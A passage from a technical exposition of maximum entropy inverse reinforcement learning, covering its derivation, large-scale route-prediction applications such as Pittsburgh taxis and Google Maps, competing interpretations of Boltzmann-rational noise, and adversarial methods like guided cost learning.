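Ziebart and his co-authors started from the ambiguity that Abbeel and Ng had left open. Many policies can have the same feature counts as the demonstrator, and the observer needs some principle for choosing among them. Their answer was the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957: choose the most random distribution that agrees with the data, since any other choice adds a preference that the data don't support. In the form that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) gave it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal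 Entropy*, the problem is to

maximise H(π) = E_π[−Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)] subject to E_π[f] = f_D.

H(π) is the causal entropy. Nothing in this problem mentions a reward. One appears when we solve it by the standard method for constrained problems, which attaches a price to each constraint. The result is the Lagrangian:

Λ(π,w) = H(π) + w·(E_π[f] − f_D).

The vector w holds the prices, or multipliers, one for each feature. For fixed w, the term w·f_D doesn't depend on the policy. The rest is the expected total of w·φ(s,a) plus the entropy of the action choices, which is exactly what a soft-optimal agent with reward w·φ maximises. The best policy therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equations, and the largest value of the Lagrangian is

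g(w) = V_w(s_1) − w·f_D,

where V_w(s_1) is the soft value of the starting state. In a deterministic environment V_w(s_1) equals log Z(w), so g(w) is simply −L(w). Finding the prices that enforce the constraint means minimising g, and this is the same as maximising the likelihood. The multipliers are the reward weights.

In the park example, maximizing entropy alone would have the cyclist ride through the park half the time. At a park share of 0.8, entropy falls at a rate of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, per unit increase in the share. A reward of 1.386 for the park offsets that loss and keeps the share at 0.8. In this view, the weight measures how strongly matching the data pushes the policy away from randomness. Interpreting the weight as the strength of a preference also requires assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, and Gleave and Toyer say only that the resemblance to the ordinary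 Bellman equations makes this interpretation "(somewhat) justified".

The derivation assumes that some policy can produce the demonstrated counts and that the solution gives every action nonzero probability. The cyclist who always takes the park route violates the second assumption, but matching the counts only to within the tolerance restores it.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss when an adversary may pick any demonstrator whose feature counts match the data. The loss is the average of −log p over the demonstrator's actions, where p is the probability the observer gave to each action taken. For example, if the park has a north path and a south path with identical features, and the observer knows only that 80 per cent of trips go through the park, the maximum entropy prediction is 40 per cent for each path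 and 20 per cent for the street. Its loss is 1.05 however the cyclist divides the park trips between the two paths. An observer who guessed 70 per cent north and 10 per cent south would have a loss of 2.16 if the cyclist always took the south path through the park.

Whether the original problem is convex depends on the variables used to state it. Gleave and Toyer state it in terms of the action probabilities at each step and call it non-convex in general, because expected feature counts depend on products of those probabilities. It becomes convex when stated in terms of the probabilities of whole action sequences, or of occupancy measures. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, use occupancy measures to extend the method to very large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of all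 the others. For linear rewards, they obtain a convex dual problem and prove that gradient descent with a fixed step size solves it if the observer knows the population's long-run feature averages exactly.

### Whole trajectories and causal entropy

The 2008 method maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, and the 2010 method replaced this with causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. In a deterministic environment the transition entropy is zero, so the two methods coincide.

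When transitions are random, the second part favours actions with uncertain results. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, and another leads to one of two equally good states by coin toss. With no reward, causal entropy is largest when the agent takes each action half the time. Trajectory entropy is largest when the agent takes the coin-toss action two thirds of the time, because the toss adds log 2 of entropy whenever the agent takes that action.

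For random environments, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues did not use that rule but weighted each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions, an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. This weighting treats the coin toss and the certain action equally when all outcomes are equally good. When some outcomes are better than others, it leads to the optimistic recursion of the previous section, which the causal version replaces with the soft Bellman equations.

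The 2010 experiments included a game of pursuit on a four-by-four grid. Three agents moved in turn, their moves often failed, and each was rewarded or penalised for sharing a cell with each of the others. The researchers generated the behaviour by planning optimally over a randomly chosen number of future steps, so the agents were not soft-optimal. In six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' next actions better than the earlier approach.

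A second test used a simulated helicopter and five clumsy attempts at hovering. Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than every alternative by a margin. It produced a poor controller because no reward made such clumsy flights optimal. The causal method recovered a cost function whose optimal controller hovered better than the demonstrator had. Because the cost is quadratic, this controller is guaranteed never to be worse than the demonstrations, but that guarantee doesn't hold for rewards in general.

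The two derivations also give different gradients when transitions are random and data are scarce. Suppose a gamble has a 1 in 100 chance of paying off, and a demonstrator takes it 100 times and happens to win twice. The raw feature counts then contain twice as many prizes as expected, and a fit to those counts would overestimate the prize's reward, partly because of luck. The likelihood of the demonstrator's choices avoids this problem because it depends only on which actions the demonstrator took in which states. Gleave and Toyer's proof that the two gradients agree assumes that the demonstrated transitions match the true probabilities, which is approximately right for large samples. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey recommend computing both sets of counts from the known transition probabilities.

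### Fitting the value function first

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, remove the repeated planning by changing what the observer fits. They work with Todorov's linearly solvable problems, in which the controller incurs a cost for changing the passive dynamics p(s'|s), the system's transition probabilities when left alone. The optimal behaviour is then

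π(s'|s) = p(s'|s) exp(V(s')) / Σ_s'' p(s''|s) exp(V(s'')).

The formula contains values but no rewards. The observer can treat the value of each state as an unknown number and choose the numbers that make the recorded transitions most probable. This log-likelihood is concave and easy to compute, and the only data it needs are how often the demonstrator left and entered each state. For tasks that end on reaching a goal, the reward then follows in one step:

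r(s) = V(s) − log Σ_s' p(s'|s) exp(V(s')).

The usual approach is to guess a reward, plan to find the values, and compare the resulting behaviour with the data. Computing rewards from values takes only arithmetic, with no planning. In the park example, if both routes are equally likely under the passive dynamics, the 80 to 20 split implies that their values differ by ln 4. If each route then leads straight home, their rewards also differ by ln 4.

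Dvijotham and Todorov show that the 2008 method solves their problem in the special case of uniform passive dynamics. On grid worlds with obstacles, that method gave the same answer as their shortcut but took about 20 times as long. They gave each algorithm the true visit frequencies instead of a finite sample, so the comparison tested speed more than learning from data. The grids were ordinary MDPs converted approximately into the linearly solvable form. The recovered policy's cost was 6 per cent above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3 per cent on the largest.

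The shortcut is less attractive when the demonstrators have many goals. A taxi driver who dislikes left turns dislikes them on every trip, so one set of reward weights works for all destinations. But the value of a street corner depends on where the driver is going, so the observer would have to fit a new value function for each destination. Both large studies of road users fitted the reward directly.

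### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS recordings from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible moves between them, and made each trip's destination an absorbing state with zero reward. They described each route by 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind.

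They discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing. To speed up computation, they compared each driver's route with a limited class of reasonably good routes. They then tested how well each model predicted a driver's route from the start and the destination.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of a route |
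|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Lowest-cost route, using the softmax model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure. It beat the fastest route, which shows that the drivers cared about more than time, or at least that the features captured something the travel-time estimates missed. It beat the softmax model by only about a percentage point of distance. The gap in log-probability is more impressive, because on a typical trip maximum entropy gave the driver's route nearly three times the probability the softmax model did.

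The model assigns probabilities to routes, so it can also be used to predict where a driver is heading. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination after a partial trip from A to B is proportional to its prior probability times the ratio Z(B → destination)/Z(A → destination), where Z(X → Y) is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from X to Y. A driver heading west has made little progress towards an eastern destination, so the ratio for that destination is small.

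Several Bayesian methods use the softmax model in the table. It assumes that the driver may err at the current junction but will drive optimally afterwards. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The first junction has two equally good options, so the softmax model gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. On the return trip, where the junctions come in a different order, these probabilities can change. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues regard this as a defect, and their model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

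Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view of a similar case. They argue that if two of the three routes differ only over a few metres, a traveller would hardly consider them two routes, so probabilities near 50, 25 and 25 per cent are reasonable. The disagreement affects the recovered reward as well as prediction. If the observer's map shows two paths through the park, the share of 80 per cent implies a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, which is half the weight for a single path, even though only the map's level of detail has changed and the cyclist's behaviour is the same. Mai and colleagues add a second function to the model, fitted along with the reward, that can partly correct for overlapping routes. Their version recovered routes better than the standard one on real taxi data.

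### Google Maps

The largest published application is also about routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward to the world's road network, which they modelled with 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from two weeks of navigation by users of the app. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years on a large cluster.

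They learned a reward rather than a policy because a policy would need a separate instruction at each road segment for every possible destination, while a reward needs only one score per segment. The company can compute the scores in advance and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request, so it needs the probability model only during training.

Barnes and colleagues also had to deal with a partition function that can be infinite. On a map with loops, there are infinitely many routes to any destination. Longer routes have lower rewards, but there are more of them, and the sum diverges if their number grows faster than their weight in the sum shrinks. For example, suppose that a cyclist at a junction can ride round either of two loops, each with a reward of −0.5, before going home. Each extra loop multiplies the number of routes by 2 and the weight of each route by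 e^−0.5, or about 0.61. Their combined weight therefore grows by a factor of about 1.21 with each extra loop, and the sum diverges even though every loop has a negative reward. The sum is finite only if each loop's reward is below −ln 2, or about −0.69. Barnes and colleagues prove the general version of this condition. In training, the error jumped when rewards came close to zero, which they controlled by choosing starting values and step sizes carefully.

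Their own algorithm avoids the problem by applying the soft Bellman equations for a fixed number of steps and assuming that the traveller follows the best route after that. It reduces to maximum margin planning with no soft steps, to the softmax model from the taxi study with one, and to maximum entropy with unlimited steps. Using ten steps gave the best accuracy and made training 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many nearby routes and approximating the rest.

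The headline result is a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality, measured by how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. These are relative gains over a baseline that combines travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of routes, a gain of 15.9 per cent. The gain was 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers such as mopeds, which the researchers could test only in nine metropolitan areas.

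Most of the improvement came from a more detailed reward. For cars in the nine areas, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7 per cent of trips. Maximum entropy with a linear reward matched 45.2 per cent. Combining a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment, which took 360 million parameters worldwide, raised this to 50.1 per cent. Switching from maximum entropy to the new algorithm added only 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.051. Some allowance for noise did matter, though. With the same detailed reward, a neural version of maximum margin planning reached only 46.8 per cent.

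A separate parameter for each road is harder to interpret as a preference than a weight on left turns. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. The fitted model corrected this with a large positive reward for the gated segment. This reward improves the directions, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer that segment. Parameters for individual roads also don't apply to other roads, and models trained in one region did worse in others. In addition, the travellers were using the app's navigation when they produced the demonstrations, so some routes may reflect the app's suggestions as well as the travellers' preferences.

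## What the noise in the model stands for

Anyone who interprets the fitted reward as a description of what a traveller wants needs to know why the traveller sometimes takes a worse route, although Google Maps can recommend good routes without this information. A "near-optimal" traveller might like variety, have a good reason that the data left out, make a mistake, or decide that thinking harder isn't worth the effort. All four explanations can produce softmax choices in a single decision, but they imply different behaviour over several decisions and different conclusions about what is good for the person.

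### Randomness the person wants, and reasons the observer misses

On the most literal interpretation of the soft-optimal objective, the person maximises expected reward plus λ times entropy, so they give up some reward to vary their choices. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy term as a bonus for randomising and, in the next sentence, as a way to model random mistakes, but someone who likes randomness makes no mistake by randomising. Rawat and Rust doubt that people have a taste for randomness, since in their view people care about a policy only because of the rewards it brings.

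A preference for randomness also conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, in which a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes. A lottery that put the cyclist on the lane 73 per cent of the time and on the road 27 per cent would be worth 8.73, but the soft value of the junction is 9.31. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) removes the conflict by applying the averaging rule only to chance events outside the agent's control. The extra 0.58 is then the value of being able to choose, which a lottery with the same odds doesn't offer.

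Pitis derives the softmax from a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference between their values, whatever else is on offer. Let ψ(d) be this ratio for a difference of d. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, so

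ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(d/λ), which give the softmax rule. To get the entropy bonus as well, Pitis assumes that the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. Pitis calls this a strong assumption and offers the conditions as principles for designing an agent, not as findings about people.

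People might also randomise to hedge. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that maximising expected utility plus a term such as entropy can represent ambiguity aversion, where someone who is unsure what the options are worth avoids relying on any one of them.

Economists usually explain the same choices without assuming that people randomise. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at a bus company, decided in each period whether to replace a bus's engine. Rust assumed that Zurcher always made the best decision but used some information that the observer lacked, so his choices could look random to the observer. For instance, Zurcher might have treated two buses with the same mileage differently because one of the engines was making a strange noise.

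In this model the payoff of action a is r(s,a) + ε(a). The person sees the shock ε(a) before choosing, and the observer never does. The person takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Rust's model assumes that the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. With a mean of zero and a scale of λ, its formula is

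P(ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/λ − g)),

where g ≈ 0.577 is a constant that sets the mean to zero.

The best action is worth at most x only if every action is worth at most x. Multiplying the probabilities for all the actions adds up their inner exponentials, so

P(max_a [Q(s,a) + ε(a)] ≤ x) = exp(−Σ_a exp((Q(s,a) − x)/λ − g)) = exp(−exp((V(s) − x)/λ − g)),

where V(s) is the soft value. The value of the best action therefore follows a Gumbel distribution too, with mean V(s). The soft value is simply what a person expects to get from the best available action before they see the shocks.

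To find how often a particular action wins, take the probability density of its being worth x and multiply by the probability that all the others are worth less than x. The product simplifies to

exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ) · f(x),

where f is the density of the value of the best action. Since f integrates to one, the total probability of choosing a is exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), which is the softmax rule. Next period's shocks are still unknown today, so a person who plans ahead values the next state at V(s'). This gives the soft Bellman equations again. Someone who likes randomness and someone with hidden reasons therefore have identical choice probabilities in every state, for every reward and every set of transition probabilities. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, accordingly use one set of estimators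 for both. "Dynamic discrete choice" is the economists' name for models like Rust's.

The derivation also shows where the entropy comes from. Because f is the same for every action, the winning action is worth V(s) on average, whichever action it is. The average shock of a chosen action is therefore V(s) − Q(s,a), or −λ log π(a|s). The road's shock averages 1.31 points on evenings when the cyclist takes the road, and the lane's shock averages 0.31 on evenings when the cyclist takes the lane. The average over all evenings is 0.58, which equals the entropy bonus.

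An observer could distinguish the two explanations with better data. Recording the weather and the cyclist's aches would make some of the apparent noise predictable if the cyclist had hidden reasons for the choices, but not if the cyclist randomised for its own sake.

The exact match depends on Rust's assumptions, which Rawat and Rust call restrictive and attribute to computational convenience. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no simple formula for the choice probabilities. A sore knee that lasts a week would break the assumption that shocks are independent over time. The Gumbel distribution does have some theoretical support. Pitis cites a 1977 proof by John Yellott that, with three or more options and independent shocks from one distribution, only the Gumbel satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

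### Mistakes, and the cost of avoiding them

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the softmax to different values. Their demonstrator chooses with probabilities

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q*(s,a)/λ), where Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) max_a' Q*(s',a').

Q* is the ordinary optimal value, as in the softmax model from the taxi study. The demonstrator knows these values but doesn't always act on them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "noisy optimality" and notes that most current algorithms assume noisy, exact or soft optimality. Noisy and soft optimality are both often called "Boltzmann rationality", which makes them easy to confuse.

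Ramachandran and Amir's method is Bayesian. The observer starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and uses the choice rule to calculate how probable the demonstrations would be under each one. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior distribution over rewards. Suppose the cyclist gets 10 points for reaching home, and the observer thinks the penalty for traffic is either 2 points or 1, with equal probability. At λ = 1, the cyclist would take the lane 73 per cent of the time if the penalty were 2, and 50 per cent if it were 1. If the cyclist takes the lane on eight evenings out of ten, the evidence is six times as probable under the larger penalty, and the observer's probability for that penalty rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

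Unlike a single best-fitting reward, a posterior shows how uncertain the observer should still be. When two rewards predict the same choices, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. Stating a prior can also make hidden assumptions explicit. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin rule, originally offered as a heuristic, picks the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero.

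Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has too many possible rewards to check them all, so it samples from the posterior and has to solve a planning problem for each new candidate. According to Gleave and Toyer, researchers had by 2022 demonstrated it only in fairly simple settings, such as small MDPs.

A person who makes mistakes may know that they will make more. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), a study of foraging, replaces the maximum in the equation for Q* with an average over the agent's own softmax choices. The agent therefore expects to make errors later and avoids situations where they would lose a lot of reward. Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator, by contrast, plans as if all its future choices will be optimal, even though it will keep making errors.

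Some mistakes may be worth making, because avoiding them takes effort. Suppose a person has a default way of acting, π₀, and incurs a cost for departing from it equal to λ times the KL divergence. They maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − λ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s)),

and the solution is π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ). If the default is to pick at random, this is the softmax rule, and λ is the price of deliberation.

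The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived such a rule in 2015 from the cost of information. In their model, as Rawat and Rust explain it, a person first decides how much to find out about the options and then chooses among them. When the person gathers the best amount of information, the choices take a softmax form. The model covers a single decision, and Rawat and Rust point out that extending it to sequences of decisions would require tracking what the person has already learned.

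*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats sequences of decisions. It penalises the agent for departing from a default policy, with further penalties for how it models the environment and updates its beliefs. The observer can then estimate traits such as flexibility or optimism alongside the reward.

Habits can look like preferences if the observer ignores the default. Suppose a cyclist takes the park route 80 per cent of the time when riding without thinking, but doesn't care which way they go. The cyclist has nothing to gain from deliberating, so they keep to the habit. An observer who assumes a uniform default would fit the same weight of 1.386 as for the park-lover in the previous section.

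### Three worthless options

A two-step example can distinguish between explanations of the noise that a single decision can't. Let λ = 1, with no discounting. One action ends the task immediately with a reward of zero. The other leads to a second choice among three options, each also worth zero.

Under the soft-value model, the second choice has a value of ln(e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁰) = ln 3, or 1.10. The person picks the branching action with probability e^(ln 3)/(e⁰ + e^(ln 3)) = 3/4, and each of the four endings has a probability of 1/4. Under Ramachandran and Amir's model, the second choice has the value of its best option, which is zero. Both first actions then have a value of zero, so the person picks the branching action half the time, and each of its three endings has a probability of 1/6.

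Changing the options separates the models further. Suppose the branching action leads instead to two options, worth 0 and −1. Someone who expects to pick the worse one 27 per cent of the time will value the branch at −0.27. Someone who has to deliberate will value it slightly lower, because avoiding the worse option takes effort.

| Model of the person | Value of the branch: three options worth 0 | How often the person takes it | Value of the branch: options worth 0 and −1 | How often the person takes it |
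|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for randomness, or hidden reasons | 1.10 | 75% | 0.31 | 58% |
| Mistakes, without foresight | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Mistakes, with foresight | 0 | 50% | −0.27 | 43% |
| Costly deliberation, uniform default | 0 | 50% | −0.38 | 41% |

Whether the extra ln 3 (about 1.10) is a real benefit depends on which explanation is true. It is real for someone who enjoys varying their choices or values being able to choose, and they would give up as much as 1.10 points of reward to keep the three options. It is also real for someone with hidden reasons, because the best of three shocks averages 1.10 even though each shock averages zero. For example, a restaurant with three equally good dishes is better than one with a single dish if the diner doesn't yet know what they will feel like eating.

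Someone who merely makes mistakes gains nothing from having more options, because all three are worth nothing. Someone for whom deliberation takes effort doesn't gain either, because they can pick among the three at random without effort and be exactly as well off as if they had ended the task at once. An observer who sees a 50–50 split and fits soft values to it will conclude that the branch carries a hidden penalty of 1.10, when in these cases it carries none.

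Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, express the disagreement as a parameter, κ, that an observer can estimate. They start from a model like Rust's and subtract κ log n from the value of any future choice among n options. This gives the soft-value model at κ = 0 and the deliberation model with a uniform default at κ = 1, where adding a second, equally good option to a single one does not change the value. A person with κ = 0.5 would take the three-way branch 63 per cent of the time. Every κ gives the same probabilities for a single decision, so estimating κ requires data on choices that affect later choices.

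The parameter κ also affects when people want to make decisions. A person with κ = 0 likes making decisions and, because of discounting, wants to make them early, while one with κ of 1 or more prefers to put them off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki argue that if people typically prefer to postpone decisions, this is a reason to allow for a positive κ. Such a preference would also count against applying the standard soft-value model to people without checking that it fits.

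Even if the noise reflects hidden reasons, the full ln 3 requires a separate shock for each option. Three doors into the same room would share whatever makes the room attractive that day, so the second and third doors would add nothing. Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960. It is now known as the red bus/blue bus problem, in which the model predicts that painting half the buses a different colour will draw passengers away from the train. Pitis gives a modern version in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of each other. The softmax puts 91 per cent of the probability on the paraphrases.

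The usual fix is the nested logit model, which puts similar options into groups and gives each group its own, lower temperature. In the three-way example, halving the temperature within the group halves the bonus to 0.55, and the person takes the branch 63 per cent of the time. As the group's temperature approaches zero, the options become perfect duplicates and the share falls to 50 per cent. Whether the model should predict 75 or 50 per cent therefore depends partly on what counts as a distinct option, which is also what Mai and colleagues and Ziebart and colleagues disagreed about for routes. A person with κ = 0.5 and a person who sees the three options as similar would behave identically in this example.

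Pitis describes the choice between soft and ordinary values as a design decision about whether an agent should value its own ability to choose. An observer of a person can't settle this by design, because whether the person benefits from the extra options is a matter of fact.

### Strong preferences or steady choices

Choices reveal only the reward divided by the temperature. Doubling both doubles every Q and V in the soft Bellman equations, so Q/λ and all the choice probabilities stay the same. If a cyclist takes the lane 90 per cent of the time and the road 10 per cent, the gap between the two advantages is λ ln 9, or about 2.2 points at λ = 1 and 22 points at λ = 10. More observations of the same kind won't show which is right. van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1, as is standard, and report rewards in the resulting units. Pitis calls any claim about the right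 temperature "vacuous" unless something else fixes the scale of the reward.

One person's weights can still be compared with each other, because the temperature λ cancels in their ratio. If the fitted weights are −2 for riding in traffic and −0.5 for each minute of travel, the cyclist would ride four extra minutes to avoid traffic, whatever λ is.

Recovered rewards don't reliably show which of two people cares more about a choice. Suppose Ana takes the lane 90 per cent of the time, and Ben takes the road 60 per cent of the time. If λ = 1 for both, Ana prefers the lane by 2.20 points and Ben prefers the road by 0.41, so Ana's preference is more than five times as strong. But Ben may care just as much and choose more noisily. He might like variety more, respond to more things that the observer can't see, make more mistakes or find deliberation harder.

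The problem matters when someone adds the recovered rewards to make a decision for both Ana and Ben. With λ = 1 for each, the total favours the lane by 1.79 points. If Ben's temperature is ten times Ana's, his preference for the road is 4.05 points on Ana's scale, and the total favours the road. Setting everyone's temperature to 1 gives more weight to people who choose consistently. Converting the rewards into minutes of travel time gives both people the same unit, but a minute may matter more to Ben than to Ana.

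The same problem arises within one person whose skill varies. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) introduces the inverse temperature, 1/λ, to represent how close choices are to optimal, from random at zero to perfect at infinity. For a given reward this works as a measure of skill, since Pitis proves that a soft-optimal agent's actual expected return never rises as the temperature rises. But using a single temperature assumes that the person is equally skilled in every situation. A difference of one point must then produce the same error rate on a familiar street and in a strange city, whether the rider is rested or tired.

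Suppose avoiding traffic is worth 1.1 points to a cyclist everywhere, and the cyclist's temperature λ is 0.5 near home and 2 in an unfamiliar district. The cyclist takes the quieter route 90 per cent of the time near home and 63 per cent in the unfamiliar district. An observer who sets λ = 1 in both places infers preferences of 2.2 and 0.55 points, and concludes that traffic bothers the cyclist four times as much near home.

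Allowing a different temperature in every state doesn't solve this, because any split between 50 and 100 per cent then fits any positive preference. The observer again learns only the direction of each preference, as with the inequalities for a perfect demonstrator. If the observer assumes instead that traffic bothers the cyclist equally in both places, the same data imply a temperature four times as high in the unfamiliar district. The observer has to assume that either the preference or the temperature is the same in both places, and the cyclist's choices can't show which assumption is correct.

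## Adversarial methods and what their discriminators learn

The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues applied to Pittsburgh's roads needs known transition probabilities and repeated planning, neither of which is feasible for a robot arm. The arm's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, there is no model of how the objects it handles will slide or tip, and the partition function Z would have to cover every movement the arm could make.

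In 2016 researchers showed that samples from a policy trained alongside the reward could replace the sum. This procedure turned out to be a game between the policy and a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator or the policy. These methods imitate well, but whether the trained discriminator contains a usable reward depends on its form.

### Estimating the partition function from samples

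Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z by importance sampling. This technique takes samples from a convenient distribution and corrects for how often that distribution produces each one. Let r(τ) be the total reward of trajectory τ, and let q(τ) be the probability that some sampling policy produces it. With λ = 1, as in the rest of this section unless stated otherwise,

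Z = Σ_τ exp(r(τ)) = E_q[exp(r(τ))/q(τ)].

The observer runs the sampling policy, computes exp(r(τ))/q(τ) for each trajectory and takes the average. Running the robot replaces knowing its dynamics.

The quality of the estimate depends heavily on the sampling policy. For the cyclist whose lane is worth 9 and whose road is worth 8, Z is e⁹ + e⁸, or about 11,084. A policy that chooses each route with equal probability gives estimates of 16,206 from lane rides and 5,962 from road rides, which average to the right answer. A policy that takes the lane once in a thousand rides gives 2,984 almost every time and 8.1 million on the rare lane ride, so an estimate from a small sample will probably be far too low. The soft-optimal policy, which takes the lane 73 per cent of the time, gives 11,084 on every ride, so a single sample is enough.

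Finding the soft-optimal policy is exactly the planning problem that the observer wanted to avoid, and its solution changes whenever the reward does. Guided cost learning therefore improves the policy and the reward together:

1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to the stored samples.
2. Update the reward, using the stored samples to estimate Z.
3. Move the policy a limited distance towards higher reward plus entropy, and repeat.

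The second step follows the likelihood gradient, with a weighted average of samples in place of the model's exact expectation:

(1/N) Σ_i ∇r(τ_i) − Σ_j w_j ∇r(τ_j) / Σ_j w_j, where w_j = exp(r(τ_j))/q(τ_j).

The first average is over the N demonstrations and the second is over the samples. Gleave and Toyer explain that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update can be enough, because the weights correct for the policy's remaining imperfections. Limiting the size of each policy step also stops the policy from overfitting to a poor early reward.

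The estimate can still fail when none of the samples in a small batch resembles the demonstrations. Raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectories then increases the first term of the likelihood but leaves the estimate of Z unchanged, so the reward can grow without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently in practice, and they prevent it by adding the demonstrations to the samples. This requires the probability of each demonstration, which is unknown, so they approximate it with a Gaussian distribution. Some earlier methods left out the importance weights, which makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent, so it stays wrong however many samples are drawn.

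With these precautions, the reward could be a neural network that takes the robot's state as input, with no hand-designed features. A PR2 robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack. The method also needed a network design and two penalties that, according to Gleave and Toyer, particularly suit tasks with a goal to reach. When a task is too complex to yield a good general reward from a few demonstrations, the researchers suggest keeping the policy trained alongside the reward. This produces a working robot but gives up the transferable reward, which was the reason for not simply copying the demonstrator's policy.

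### The same fit as a game

Finn, Christiano and colleagues showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) that guided cost learning is a special case of training a generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique best known for generating images. A GAN has a generator, which produces artificial samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability C that a sample is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and making the generator's samples harder to distinguish from real ones.

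In the inverse problem, the demonstrations are the real samples and the policy is the generator. If both kinds of trajectory are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate:

C(τ) = p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)),

where p(τ) is the probability that the demonstrator produces τ. An ordinary GAN trains a network to output C directly. But the observer built the policy and can calculate q(τ), which leaves only p(τ) to learn. The maximum entropy model says that p(τ) = exp(r(τ))/Z, and substituting this gives

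C(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

Fitting this classifier means adjusting the reward r and the number Z until it separates demonstrations from samples as well as it can. Finn and colleagues prove that the best value of Z is the importance-sampling estimate, and that at this value the gradient for the reward equals the one in guided cost learning. The policy's side of the game also turns out to be familiar. Its objective is to raise the classifier's log-odds,

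log C(τ) − log(1 − C(τ)) = r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ),

and the average of this over the policy's own trajectories is expected reward plus entropy, minus a constant. The policy that wins the game is therefore soft-optimal for the fitted reward.

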